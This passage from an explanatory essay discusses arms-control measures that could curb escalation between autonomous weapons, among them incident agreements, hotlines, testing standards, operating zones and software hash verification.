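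Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as the Ottawa process did for landmines. RBC-Ukraine quotes Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch as saying that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. This route would produce stronger rules sooner, but the countries most likely to fight a flash war would probably not join.

### Agreements that could interrupt an escalation

Rivals that will not give up a weapon can still agree on rules for encounters between their weapons. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their navies. It required captains to keep their distance, avoid simulating attacks on the other side's ships and signal their intentions. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss complaints. In *AI and International Stability* (2021),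 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement on incidents between autonomous systems.

Such an agreement would address the start of an escalation. If both sides programmed their drones to keep a set distance and treat an abrupt turn as a fault unless other evidence confirmed an attack, fewer harmless movements would prompt a shot. The two armed forces would also have an established way to explain accidents. A government could misuse this process by calling a deliberate attack a malfunction, so each side would need to keep records it was willing to show.

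India and Pakistan used a hotline between their senior military operations officers to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. If two drone swarms exchange fire for two minutes, a call will probably come too late to prevent the first losses, but it might stop leaders from ordering a second round. A hotline is useful only if leaders can also recall their weapons or order them to stop.

Shared testing standards would take effect before any crisis. Rivals could agree to test whether a weapon stops when it loses contact, how it reacts to false sensor readings, and whether it ever responds to an attack with a larger one. They could publish the tests without revealing their software. The main worry in the racing models is that a careful rival falls behind, but neither would if both spent time on the same precautions. However, the tests cannot reproduce an encounter with an enemy's secret software, and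 better reliability may persuade a cautious government to deploy a weapon that is still dangerous.

Limits on where weapons operate may be the most practical measure, because a weapon's location can be checked by radar and satellite and is easier to verify than its software. If two groups of drones stay at least 10 kilometres apart and then fly towards each other at 150 kilometres an hour, they take two minutes to meet, which gives an officer some time to ask what is happening. Missiles would cross the same gap in seconds, so they would need much larger zones. States could also keep autonomous vehicles away from missile submarines, early-warning radars and disputed borders, where a mistake could do the most damage. Time limits would also help, since a weapon that shuts down after ten minutes has fewer chances to find the wrong target than one that searches for hours. These limits would not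 last long in a full-scale war, when each side would be trying to reach the other's forces.

Most of these agreements would be stronger if each side could check what the other's software did. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI researchers have to help design the methods for checking, because diplomats and inspectors lack the expertise. Scientists did something similar in 1958, when experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how a network of seismic and other stations could detect nuclear tests. Their work helped make later test bans possible.

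One simple tool for checking autonomous weapons might be a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. A government could deposit the hash of its drones' software with a neutral body. After an incident, investigators could calculate the hash of the software in a recovered drone and see whether it matched, without publishing the code. A match would show that the drone was running the declared version, but not that this version was safe. The government might also keep a different version for wartime, so researchers would still need a way to check drones that had not crashed.
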